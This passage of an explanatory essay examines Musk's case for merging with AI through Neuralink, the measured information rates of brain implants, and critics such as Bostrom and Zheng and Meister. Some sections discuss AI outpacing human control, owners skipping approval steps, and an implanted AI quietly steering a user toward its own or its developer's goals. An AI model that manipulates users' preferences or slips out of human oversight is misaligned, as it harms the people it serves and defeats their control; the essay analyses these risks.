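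Speech and writing also lose information, in his view. A speaker compresses a thought into words, and the listener has to guess what the speaker left out. Anyone can picture a bouquet of flowers, he told Urban, but it takes a lot of words to give someone else even a rough idea of it. Two people with implants could share the picture directly, but only if they chose to.

Musk said that if people are too slow to talk to, the AI is "just going to go by itself", and that the more separate it is, the more likely it is to turn on them. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he said that for a fast AI, waiting for a person to answer would be like talking to a tree.

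Part of the way people can lose control of AI has nothing to do with what machines want. If an AI agent works for ten seconds and then waits a minute for its owner to approve the next step, it spends six-sevenths of its time waiting. The owner therefore has a strong reason to let it continue without asking, which gives up control to save time. An implant would shorten only the time the owner spends typing, since the owner would still have to read the proposal and decide.

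Musk thinks that with a fast enough connection, the AI would stop seeming like something separate and would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and Urban thought a person whose AI had solved a problem would likewise say "I got it". The idea suddenly made sense to Urban one night, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, they both ended up confused.

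Finally, Musk wants everyone who would like an AI extension to have one, so that "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" would decide the future together. In 2018 he told Axios that the aim was to keep governments and large corporations from monopolising purely digital intelligence. He and Altman had given OpenAI the same goal.

Urban pointed out that even with a perfect interface, human thought would still be far slower than a computer. Musk agreed that more bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem, but said it was a step in the right direction. A connection a thousand times faster than typing would reduce the typist's 3,000 years to about three.

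Musk planned to begin with patients. At a presentation in July 2019, he said Neuralink would cure important diseases and ultimately "secure humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI", according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019). Kenneth Shepard, a BCI researcher at Columbia University, told Axios that healthy people were unlikely to get surgical implants soon, because regulators would require benefits that far outweigh the risks. A paralysed person has much more to gain from an implant than someone who can already type. Asked about the business model, Musk said treating brain diseases would easily pay for itself, and joked that in the long run "you could repay the loan with superhuman intelligence."

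### Keeping pace and keeping control

In Dubai, Musk said that a fast interface might solve both "the control problem and the usefulness problem". These two claims need separate evidence. The capability claim is that people joined to AI would keep pace with it, which would close the gap in premise 2 of the ant argument. The control claim is that AI joined to people would remain tied to what they want, which would remove the indifference in premise 1.

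A person joined to an AI could keep pace without being in control. For example, an investor whose implant lets an AI put ideas directly into her mind might outperform everyone else. But if the AI also influences which ideas appeal to her, she may be pursuing its goals, or its developer's, while believing they are her own. Urban similarly worried that a hacker might change how someone votes without the person ever finding out.

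People could also stay in control of AI without keeping pace with it. The elderly owner of a company may understand very little of what her engineers do, but they will still build what she asks for if they are loyal and she can tell whether they have done it. An AI with the right goals could serve people in the same way without anyone needing an implant.

Musk supports the control claim mainly with a comparison to the layers of the brain. The cortex is much better at planning than the limbic system, but a lot of its effort goes toward satisfying the limbic system's drives for food, sex and comfort. This is a real example of a cleverer part serving a simpler one. But the two parts evolved together and die together, whereas an AI in a data centre would survive its user.

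Spreading AI over billions of people raises a different problem, because loyal AIs would serve whatever their users wanted. Urban expected the spread to provide checks and balances, since a world full of Supermen could restrain any one of them. That could work if defence is about as easy as attack. But if anyone joined to an AI could release a deadly plague, and one person in a billion wanted to, a world of 8 billion joined people would have eight who were able and willing to do it.

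### Other routes to a merger

Altman made his case in the 2017 essay "The Merge". Like Musk, he thought the process had already begun, because phones and social media feeds were directing what people did and how they felt. His argument rests more on rivalry than on bandwidth. He wrote that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it would be better for everyone to be on one team. Otherwise people might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", a bootloader being a small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed. According to Inc. Russia, he expected the merge sometime between 2025 and 2075 and considered it the best case for human survival.

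Altman suggested that the merge could happen without brain implants if everyone became close friends with a chatbot. That would be far easier than operating on billions of people, but it does much less to answer the ant argument. It wouldn't speed up anyone's thinking, and the chatbot, being more capable, may do most of the persuading.

He has since co-founded a BCI company, Merge Labs. Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026) reported in January that it had raised $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital and others. Inc. Russia gives the company's valuation as $850 million and points out that Merge Labs might bring OpenAI more users, while OpenAI's technology might raise the value of a startup connected to its chief executive.

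Neuralink's robot sews threads carrying electrodes into the brain. Merge Labs instead plans to connect with neurons through molecules and to send and receive signals by ultrasound, which can reach deep into tissue. Infobae describes the method as detecting changes in blood flow. Blood flow takes a few seconds to respond to brain activity, so the method would be poorly suited to speeding up human output unless the molecules allow a more direct measurement of that activity.

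The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted a merger for much longer than either of them. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and its 2024 sequel, he forecast that microscopic robots would connect the human cortex to computers in the 2030s, and that this would enormously multiply human intelligence by 2045. He sees merging mainly as the next stage of human evolution and much less as a defence against machines. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup developing a nanoparticle BCI that needs no surgery. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that users would snort the particles.

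Trent McConaghy, an engineer who co-founded the data-sharing project Ocean Protocol, wants the consumer market to drive the development of BCIs. His essay "bci/acc" (short for accelerating BCIs) presents them as a practical way for people to compete with superintelligence. He would start with wearable devices that healthy people might buy for everyday uses such as sending messages silently, and use the demand to pay for faster connections. This avoids Musk's problem of expanding from patients to everyone else, but it requires devices outside the skull to be good enough to sell long before they can help close the capability gap.

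Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, worries more that people will lose track of what AI is doing than that it will attack them. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, written in early 2024, he predicts that everyone will soon have the equivalent of a ten-person company working for them, then a hundred-person company, then a thousand-person one. He thinks people will probably have to augment their brains to keep up with what these AI workers produce.

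Ball also favours devices that need no surgery, such as earbuds that measure the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull. The signal is crude, but he notes that AI is good at finding meaning in crude signals and can detect respiratory disease from a single cough. In his account, the connection also benefits the AI. People know how to do many things they can't explain, and an AI with access to brain data might learn some of this, or work out what a user wants better than the user could express it. That would mostly help with control, because an AI that is trying to follow someone's wishes can do so more closely if it understands them. He allows that better-designed ordinary software might be enough, since writing changed how people think without anyone having to alter their brain.

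Ball worries most about whether people could refuse to merge. Those who merged would probably outcompete those who didn't, "perhaps comically so", and he doubts that the market alone would protect people who opted out. Although he is deeply sceptical of regulating the merge, he thinks governments would have to protect them. The same problem applies to Musk's offer of an AI extension for "everyone who wants" one, because people who must merge to earn a living have not really chosen it.

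### Musk's position in 2026

In June 2026 Musk was still saying that Neuralink could one day give people "superhuman cybernetic abilities", according to The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026). However, he has largely stopped saying that people will stay in control.

In February Elon Musk told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that people might eventually have less than 1% of all intelligence, and that it was hard to imagine them being in charge of the rest. He said it would be foolish to assume that anyone could control machine intelligence if there were a million times as much of it as human intelligence. In July he told The Economist that people were unlikely to be in control in ten years, just as chimpanzees could not be in charge of people (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026).

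These remarks are hard to reconcile with Musk's 2017 plan. If everyone on Earth received an equal share of that machine intelligence, each person would be joined to an AI with a million times their own intelligence, the same ratio at which he calls control hopeless. Dividing AI among billions of people may prevent a monopoly, but it doesn't make the human part of any joined mind larger. The control claim could still be true if being joined to a person kept an AI loyal, but the claim would then depend entirely on the comparison with the limbic system.

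Musk now relies more on giving AI good values. He told Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see what became of humanity, because people are more interesting than rocks. Patel asked why it wouldn't find robots more interesting. Musk replied that eliminating people would free up material for very few extra robots, and that the AI would lose everything it could have learned from people. He admitted that it was a matter of probabilities. His argument resembles Christiano's hope that AI would be slightly kind, but relies on curiosity instead of kindness.

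He has also changed how he uses the comparison with apes. In 2018 he treated their small habitats as a warning. In 2026 he pointed out to Patel that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have given them protected areas instead. He hopes humans will get something better than a reserve, and expects an AI with the right values to help human civilisation expand.

Musk's near-term proposals don't depend on implants either. He wants the leading companies to hold regular calls about safety and give competitors a week or two to examine new models before release, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In a speech to staff at Cursor, a coding company he had recently bought, he said that since humanity wouldn't be able to control AI, his own company should build technology to control it automatically before its rivals did, according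 to Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*. Of the risk that remains, he said in the July interview, "Let's enjoy the ride is my philosophy at this point" (Nairametrics, *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years*, 2026). The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* remarks that this optimism is convenient for him, since his companies build AI and robots.

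On 31 December 2025, Musk announced that Neuralink would begin high-volume production of its brain implants in 2026 and move to almost entirely automated surgery. Becker's Hospital Review quotes him as saying that the implant's threads would pass through the dura, the membrane around the brain, so surgeons would no longer have to remove it. Faster and simpler surgery matters to his plan because he wants billions of users. As of September 2025, 12 people had the implant, according to Reuters' *Musk* (2025).

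The first of them was Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and received his implant in January 2024. He used to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth and can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Vance describes this in *The Merge* as having AI fused into his brain. But the implant reads signals from the part of the brain that controls movement, and any chatbot Arbaugh talks to still runs on a computer somewhere else.

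On 3 December 2026, Musk said that a person would soon receive Neuralink's second product, Blindsight. The device turns images from a camera into electrical pulses and delivers them to the visual cortex, where they produce spots of light (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*). Blindsight could greatly benefit blind people, but it carries information into the brain, and the bottleneck in Musk's argument is getting information out.

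## How much information a brain implant can carry

Neuralink's first implant, the one Arbaugh uses, sends information out of the brain. To help people keep pace with machines, it would first have to send information faster than their fingers and voice can.

### From electrodes to words

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. Arbaugh's implant has 1,024 electrodes on thin, flexible threads, and each electrode can pick up spikes from the nearest neurons. The threads lie in the motor cortex, which controls movement. Many neurons there fire more often when a person intends to move in one direction and less often when they intend to move in another. They keep doing so even after an injury has cut the brain off from the muscles.

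Software called a decoder turns these firing rates into commands. Engineers have to train it separately for each person, because the same electrode will sit next to a different neuron in every brain. Neuralink's *monkey mindpong* describes how they train it on monkeys by comparing the spikes with how the animal moves a joystick. A paralysed person can't move a joystick, so the computer moves a cursor to targets while the person imagines guiding it by hand. Once the decoder has learned which firing patterns go with which directions, the person takes over the cursor.

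In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Bliss Chapman, who then led Neuralink's brain-interface software, explains why reading commands from the brain is harder than it sounds. The neurons' resting firing rates change from day to day, which he compares to weighing rice in a different pot each time. Commands can also interfere with each other. In Arbaugh's first week, the signal for a click dropped sharply whenever he moved the cursor, which made it hard to click and drag. Some improvements since then, such as software that makes a tiny button easier to hit when Arbaugh seems to be aiming for it, don't depend on reading the brain better.

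Speech implants use electrodes in the brain areas that control the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. As the person tries to talk, the decoder estimates which of the 39 basic sounds of English they are attempting, and a language model turns the sequence of sounds into likely words.

### Counting bits

The amount of data an implant collects is a poor guide to its throughput, the useful information it delivers per second. According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, Neuralink's electrodes collect about 200 million bits per second, and the implant can send about 1 million of those to a computer over Bluetooth. Arbaugh's best throughput at the time of the article was 9.51 bits per second. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, compares this to a police speed camera,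 which needs a high-resolution photograph to read a licence plate number of only a few dozen bits.

Researchers often measure throughput with a game in which squares on a grid light up at random and the player has to select each one. Because the order is random, software can't raise the score by guessing what comes next, as it can with English text. ElonX traces the formula to a group at Stanford University around the neuroscientist Krishna Shenoy:

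bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) / seconds

N is the number of squares. The logarithm is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one of them. The formula subtracts 1 from N because the group had on-screen keyboards in mind, where one key is for deleting. Each wrong selection cancels a correct one, since a person typing would have to delete the mistake.

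Neuralink's version of the game, Webgrid, can have a 35-by-35 grid of 1,225 squares. Each correct selection then carries log₂(1,224), or about 10.3 bits. The best score ElonX found at Neuralink on this grid was 17.1 bits per second, or about 100 net correct selections a minute.

Chapman made that score by hand, not with an implant. He told Fridman that he sets the cursor to move very fast and keeps his wrist almost still, moving only his fingers. On the same grid, Arbaugh's 9.51 bits per second would be about 56 net selections a minute. Neuralink's *Play Webgrid* explains that the score also depends on how many types of click the player has to use, so two scores are fully comparable only if the settings match.

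Implants have improved quickly by this measure. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports scores of 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second for three people who tested earlier devices at Stanford in 2017. Arbaugh reached 4.6 in his first research session, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024). Some of the threads then pulled out of his brain and his score fell, but engineers rewrote the software and he reached 8.0 by May 2024. He set his record of 9.51 that summer with only about 15% of his electrodes working.

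Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on Neuralink's own publications, reports that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. Several Neuralink participants had reached that range by January 2026, and one, Nick, passed 10 within a week of starting. The best implant users can therefore control a cursor about as well as an ordinary person with a mouse, but not nearly as well as Chapman.

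Adding electrodes will probably help less than one might expect. Chapman said that control improves roughly with the logarithm of the number of channels, so each doubling adds roughly the same gain. If each doubling added one bit per second, going from 1,000 electrodes to a million, which is about ten doublings, would add only about ten bits per second. He cautioned that nobody knew whether this pattern would hold past 1,024 channels. Extra electrodes could also make control more reliable and give the user more commands, such as different types of click, each triggered by a different imagined finger movement.

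Musk has talked about needing megabits per second. In Webgrid, one megabit per second would mean nearly 100,000 correct selections every second. Chapman guessed that the limit for a person playing the game was 20 to 40 bits per second, because the player still has to see each target and react to it. So a megabit connection would have to carry something other than choices a person makes one at a time.

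### Speech and typing

Implants that decode speech have improved even more than those that move a cursor, mainly in accuracy.

| Year | Participant | Words per minute | Word errors | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pat Bennett, Stanford | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 |
| 2023 | A woman paralysed by a stroke, San Francisco | 78 | 25% | 1,024 |
| 2024 | Casey Harrell, UC Davis | 32 | 2.5% | 125,000 |
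| 2026 | Casey Harrell, at home | 56 | Under 1% in tests | 125,000 |

Bennett has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. UA.News' *Brain implant helped woman communicate 62 words per minute* describes about 25 training sessions, of around four hours each, in which she tried to repeat hundreds of sentences. Her error rate was 9.1% when the vocabulary was limited to 50 words. The San Francisco system was faster but could produce only 1,024 words. Its electrodes sat on the surface of the brain, where they disturb less tissue but record the combined activity of many neurons.

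Harrell also has ALS. In 2023 a surgeon placed four arrays totaling 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that coordinates speech, according to UC Davis Health (2026). *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control*, published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, without researchers present. He produced almost 2 million words and kept a full-time job. The accuracy of over 99% comes from tests in which he tried to say words shown on a screen. In his own conversations, he rated 92% of sentences as at least mostly correct.

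Harrell had typed only 6.3 words per minute using head movements, according to The Compute Optimist's *AI Is Helping People With Paralysis Reclaim Their Voices*. The implant made him almost nine times as fast. In a separate study published in 2025, he used a system that turned his brain activity directly into a synthetic voice in real time. It conveyed changes of tone and emphasis that text leaves out, and he could also sing with it.

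Healthy speakers are still much faster. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives 160 words per minute for ordinary conversation and 36 for typing on a phone. Harrell therefore communicates faster than most people text, but about a third as fast as they talk.

Typing implants decode attempted finger movements. The faster of two participants in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* reached 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports up to 40 words per minute for Neuralink participants but gives no error rate. It also says Neuralink is aiming for 140 words per minute in a trial of speech decoding.

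Reading the brain without surgery is far less accurate. Meta recorded nine healthy volunteers with a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields while they typed. Its latest system got 39% of the words wrong on average and 22% for the best participant, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. When the signal was weak, the system's language model sometimes made up a fluent sentence, which makes the error easy to miss. One volunteer typed a sentence beginning "cars are not allowed", and the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs".

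### Writing into the brain

Reading from the brain and writing to it pose different problems. A decoder can learn to interpret whatever spikes its electrodes pick up, and the user can see its mistakes on a screen and correct them. An implant that writes information has to make neurons fire in a pattern the brain can use, but the current from an electrode spreads to many nearby neurons, including some that normally have different functions.

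About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that these fibres can carry up to about 100 million bits per second. The paper calls implants that stimulate the retina "altogether unsuccessful", because every recipient remained legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business.

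In October 2025, the New England Journal of Medicine published a trial of PRIMA, a 378-pixel chip that sits under the retina of people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Of the 32 people tested after a year, 26 could see meaningfully better, and many could read letters and words again. The chip uses the surviving cells in the eye. Neuralink's Blindsight would bypass the eye, so it might help people whose optic nerves no longer work, but it can't use the processing that the retina normally does. Musk expects its resolution to be low at first, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*.

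Touch may need less detail to be useful. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) cites an experiment in which a person controlled a robotic arm better when brain stimulation produced touch sensations. But Jiang doubts that anyone could copy a skill into the brain in the same way. Playing the piano depends on the player's own hands, muscles and years of correcting errors, so one pianist's brain activity would not fit another's body.

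### Who has implants now

More than 30 people had received Neuralink implants by November 2026, up from 21 in January. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that US regulators had just allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. The implant is still experimental, and the company has not announced how many people will take part or how long the trial will run.

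Its competitors make different trade-offs between throughput and surgery. Synchron's device reaches the brain through a vein, so surgeons don't have to open the skull, but it records from farther away. Paradromics, a rival, estimates that devices of this kind manage about 1 bit per second and electrodes on the brain's surface about 10. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2025) gives these estimates and reports over 200 bits per second for Paradromics' own device.

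The 200 figure comes from animals. Paradromics played sequences of tones to sheep and measured how well its software could identify them from activity in the part of the brain that handles sound. This shows that the device can pick up a lot of information, but a sheep hearing tones isn't choosing anything. Live in the Future's *421 Electrodes Just Outperformed 1,024* divides this result and Neuralink's by each device's number of electrodes and finds a gap of at least 48 times. The comparison is misleading because only the Neuralink figure depends on how fast a person can pick targets.

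Chinese teams have also put implants in people. A device developed at Tsinghua University, first implanted in 2023, has only eight electrodes and rests outside the membrane around the brain. In March 2025 surgeons in Shanghai implanted a device from the company StairMed in a man who had lost all four limbs, and he learned to play chess and racing games with it. Beinao-1, from a Beijing institute, has 128 channels and sits on the brain's surface.

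### The case for a limit of ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, like Musk, put typing at about 10 bits per second. Musk attributes this limit to the fingers, but Zheng and Meister think human thought itself runs at about that speed.

They used about a century of existing studies and records, which Zheng went through, and ran no new experiments. In Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, she says she didn't believe the result at first. They ask how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. Pressing a key slightly harder doesn't count, because the same letter appears.

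An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability, and type much more slowly when the letters are random. By the same method, a presenter speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits per second.

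To find out whether slow muscles set the limit, Zheng and Meister looked at how fast people take in information. In blindfolded speedcubing, the player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or 2⁶⁵, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. He then solved it in a little over 7 seconds, so using his hands didn't take much longer than studying the cube.

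Memory contests give similar results. One champion memorised 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. Another memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so this was about 18 bits per second.

The senses collect far more than this. Each of the eye's 6 million cone cells can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to 10⁹, or 100 million times what a person uses. Meister told The Transmitter in *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'* that nobody has a good explanation for this ratio.

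The same method can be used to compare speech implants with cursors. Harrell's 56 words a minute come to about 4.7 bits per second, and the 78 words a minute from San Francisco come to 6.5. A high Webgrid score does not mean that someone can write that fast. According to ElonX, people who type by pointing at letters usually manage only about 40 correct characters a minute, which is less than 1 bit per second of English. Each selection on a grid of random targets can carry several bits, but selecting a letter conveys much less when that letter is easy to guess.

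Zheng and Meister conclude that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes he had, and that he "could just use a telephone". They think most disabled people would also do better without surgery. A computer could describe the scene to a blind person. Most paralysed people can speak, so they could tell a robot what to do in a few words.

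### Replies from scientists and implant makers

The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's own table lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects, and 39 for speech in 17 languages. The speech figure is higher than their estimate of 13 partly because it measures the information in the sounds rather than the words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives the same two values for sounds and words. A factor of four hardly matters to a puzzle about a factor of 100 million, though a person would benefit greatly from communicating four times as fast. Even 40 bits per second is tiny beside the trillion Musk gave for a computer.

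Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

Angle, who has implants to sell, replies that recording the position of 14 groups of joints, with ten possible positions each, ten times a second would take 14 × log₂(10) × 10, or about 465 bits per second. He uses this to show that the body can do more than the mind seems to require of it, which supports Zheng and Meister. His company's later article, *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, uses the same number to object that people limited to 10 bits per second couldn't manage the simplest daily tasks. That doesn't follow, because the calculation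 treats every joint as if the person chose its position independently ten times a second. Someone who decides to walk across a room leaves nearly all of that to reflexes and habit.

Angle is more convincing about what patients want. He imagines a carnival game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a picture of a cat and into the right hoop on seeing a dog. Choosing a hoop takes only one bit of information. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, but would miss most of the fun. This is a good reason to build implants that restore rich sensations and fine movement, but it doesn't show that they would let a healthy person send information to a computer any faster.

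Jiang, who declares no competing interests, takes a middle position. The existing measurements all come from people using their natural bodies, so they don't rule out faster thought inside the brain. But an implant that could read more of the brain would also pick up words that a person was reading silently, considering or deliberately holding back. Someone has to decide which of these belong in the message, and a person can make only so many such decisions a second. Jiang therefore expects large gains at first, as implants bypass damaged nerves and make fewer errors, and much smaller gains later.

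Musk's supporters might reply that a true merger wouldn't need anyone to approve each message. DJ Seo, Neuralink's president, points to the 200 to 300 million fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. People don't feel like a left self and a right self exchanging messages. If an implant could work like those fibres, the limit on deliberate choices might not apply to it. But it would need about 200,000 times as many connections as Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes, and it would have to write into the brain as well as read from it. The two halves of a brain also grow up together, unlike a brain and a computer.

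We can't tell from present devices whether the body or the mind is the bottleneck. If an implant user scored far above Chapman on Webgrid, or held a conversation at 300 words a minute, that would be strong evidence for Musk's view. Nobody has come close, but that may be because today's electrodes record from so few neurons. For now, a healthy person who replaced a mouse with an implant could at best hope to do as well as before, and one who replaced speech or sight would send or receive far less information.

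## Whether a faster connection would make people more capable

A faster connection could close the capability gap only if a slow connection is what holds people back. Learning to type ten times faster, for example, does not make someone ten times better at physics. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that connection speed is mostly not what limits people.

### Bostrom's objection

He began with the risks of surgery. Implanting electrodes can cause infection, bleeding and mental decline, and the electrodes can shift. In one study he cited, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group at verbal fluency, selective attention, naming colours and remembering words. A healthy person would want a very large benefit to accept these risks. Newer implants that stay near the brain's surface may well be safer, so this part of the objection could weaken with time.

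Bostrom also thought that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from a screen and their own hands. By his figure, the retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is already there to make sense of them. (Zheng and Meister's upper estimate is ten times higher, which only helps his case.)

Understanding takes much longer than seeing. A student can see a whole textbook page at a glance and then need an hour to follow the proof on it. An implant that delivered the page instantly would save only the time spent looking at it. To speed up understanding, it would have to improve the parts of the brain responsible for it, which Bostrom thought meant almost the whole brain. But a device that could do the work of almost the whole brain would be a human-level AI, and it would work just as well outside the body, so anyone able to build it would not need to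 implant it.

That last step assumes the parts have to improve together. If engineers learned to copy some parts of the brain long before others, a person with a few artificial parts might outperform both ordinary people and computers for a while. Bostrom's argument doesn't rule out such a period, though it gives a reason to expect it to end.

The best reply to him is that he was mostly discussing input. People take in millions of bits a second and deliberately send out about ten, so output seems to have far more room to improve. A brain-interface researcher interviewed by the University of Pennsylvania doubted that faster output would help much, because our muscles can already type faster than we can make meaningful decisions. The researcher would rather tell a robot surgeon where the tumour is and let it operate than control every movement through an implant.

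Suppose a 6,000-word report takes 20 hours to write. Typing it at 120 words a minute takes 50 minutes, so instant output would save only about 4% of the time. Faster output would help more for a designer who can picture a chair but needs all afternoon to draw it, if the picture in her head is as complete as it feels.

### The cyborg horse

In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare people with implants to a cyborg horse built with the technology of 1908, the year the Model T went on sale. They argue that nobody could have built a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car before racing cars existed, or at around the same time, even with a 20-year head start, though they accept that such a horse is possible in principle.

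Yudkowsky and Soares think the hardest part of transferring knowledge into a brain is that nobody can yet read the format the brain stores it in. One computer can copy a file to another because both store it in the same way. A person's knowledge of French depends on connections among billions of neurons, which developed differently in everyone else. An implant could send French words to the brain, as a screen can, but to give someone the ability to speak French, it would have to change those connections in just the right way. Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that partly understanding the format might give AI researchers useful ideas before biologists finished decoding it.

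Even a person who could download experiences and run ten computers by thought would face an AI that could do the same 10,000 times faster with a million computers. People who make this argument still want humans to become more intelligent, because they hope smarter people could find a way out of the danger, but they don't expect anyone to outpace a superintelligence.

The comparison leaves out the horse's abilities other than speed. A horse could find its own way home, which no Model T could do, but cars replaced horses anyway. People may have more valuable abilities to contribute to a partnership with AI, as they did for a time in chess.

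### Linking brains to brains

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as tsvibt, wants to make people far more intelligent but doesn't expect brain-computer interfaces to do it. He calls them "weaksauce" in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. His main reason is that nobody knows how to write a program that turns signals from some neurons into signals that help other neurons think.

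His earlier essay, *Prosthetic connectivity* (tsvibt, 2022), looks for exceptions. An infrared view or a built-in compass might be fun, but glasses could provide either without surgery. He is more interested in letting someone adjust a calculation by thought while watching the results change, or receive data with too many dimensions to draw. A chess player might similarly get an engine's evaluation of a move the instant she thought of it, although engines already display their preferred moves automatically.

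Benson-Tilsen would rather connect neurons to other neurons, since neurons may learn to use the link on their own. Electrodes would record activity in one part of the brain and stimulate another. Long-distance fibres and their insulation take up about half of the human brain, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's. He infers that these connections matter a great deal for intelligence, and that lack of space may have kept evolution from adding more. Wires might fit more connections into the same space.

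He estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10⁴ connections, and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably require more than 10⁶. No experiment supports the second figure, and it could easily be too low. More than 200 million fibres already connect the two halves of the brain, so another million would add less than half a percent.

Electrodes also kill neurons, and Benson-Tilsen says current ones kill more than they record. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. If each of a million electrodes killed 16, they would destroy 0.1% of it, which he thinks might be too much.

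Connecting two people might take about a hundredth as many connections, so he thinks it is worth trying soon. The pair could exchange signals with less delay than in speech, and perhaps share thoughts that neither could put into words. But according to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, Bostrom doubted that one brain could download from another, because each represents concepts in its own way. The two brains would have to learn each other's signals from scratch.

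People might learn to interpret signals from another person's brain. Deaf people learn to understand speech through cochlear implants with only about 20 electrodes. But a cochlear implant feeds into a system that evolved for hearing, and its user can check what she heard by asking. Nobody has a reference for what the brain activity behind another person's half-formed idea means. Benson-Tilsen himself is unsure that linking two people would make them much better at solving philosophical problems.

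### Why the human part limits the pair

Suppose a project would take a person 1,000 hours, and a machine works 1,000 times faster. If the person has to do 5% of the work, that part takes 50 hours, and the machine does the rest in just under one. Together they finish about 20 times faster than the person alone. Amdahl's law applies here again, so even an infinitely fast machine would save less than one more hour, because the person's part would still take 50.

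Suppose the person spends 10 of their 50 hours typing and reading the screen, and a perfect implant eliminates those 10 hours.

| Who does the work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 1,000 |
| Person and machine, with a keyboard and screen | 51 |
| Person and machine, with a perfect implant | 41 |
| Machine alone | 1 |

Removing the person saves 50 hours, compared with 10 for the implant. For the pair to finish in two hours, the person would have to think nearly 40 times faster, and a better connection wouldn't speed up their thinking.

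A company that keeps the person therefore takes 51 hours to deliver what a rival can deliver in one. It could cut the person's share to 0.1% of the work and finish in two hours, but then the person would see very little of what the machine was doing. Some customers will pay for a human check, and the law may require one. Otherwise, competition rewards removing the person unless their work improves the result.

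### What happened to human-computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that can beat them. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes a match he played against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998, the year after he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Each player could consult a PC. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. He thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Six games are too few to prove it, but if he was right, the same tool helped the weaker player more.

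In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, three grandmasters with computers and human helpers knocked out nearly all the entries that relied mainly on computers. Two American amateurs with three computers then beat the grandmasters. Kasparov credited the win to their skill at getting the machines to examine the right positions deeply.

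This is good evidence that people can add something to a machine that is better than they are. It is weaker evidence for implants, because the amateurs used ordinary computers and stood out for how they used them.

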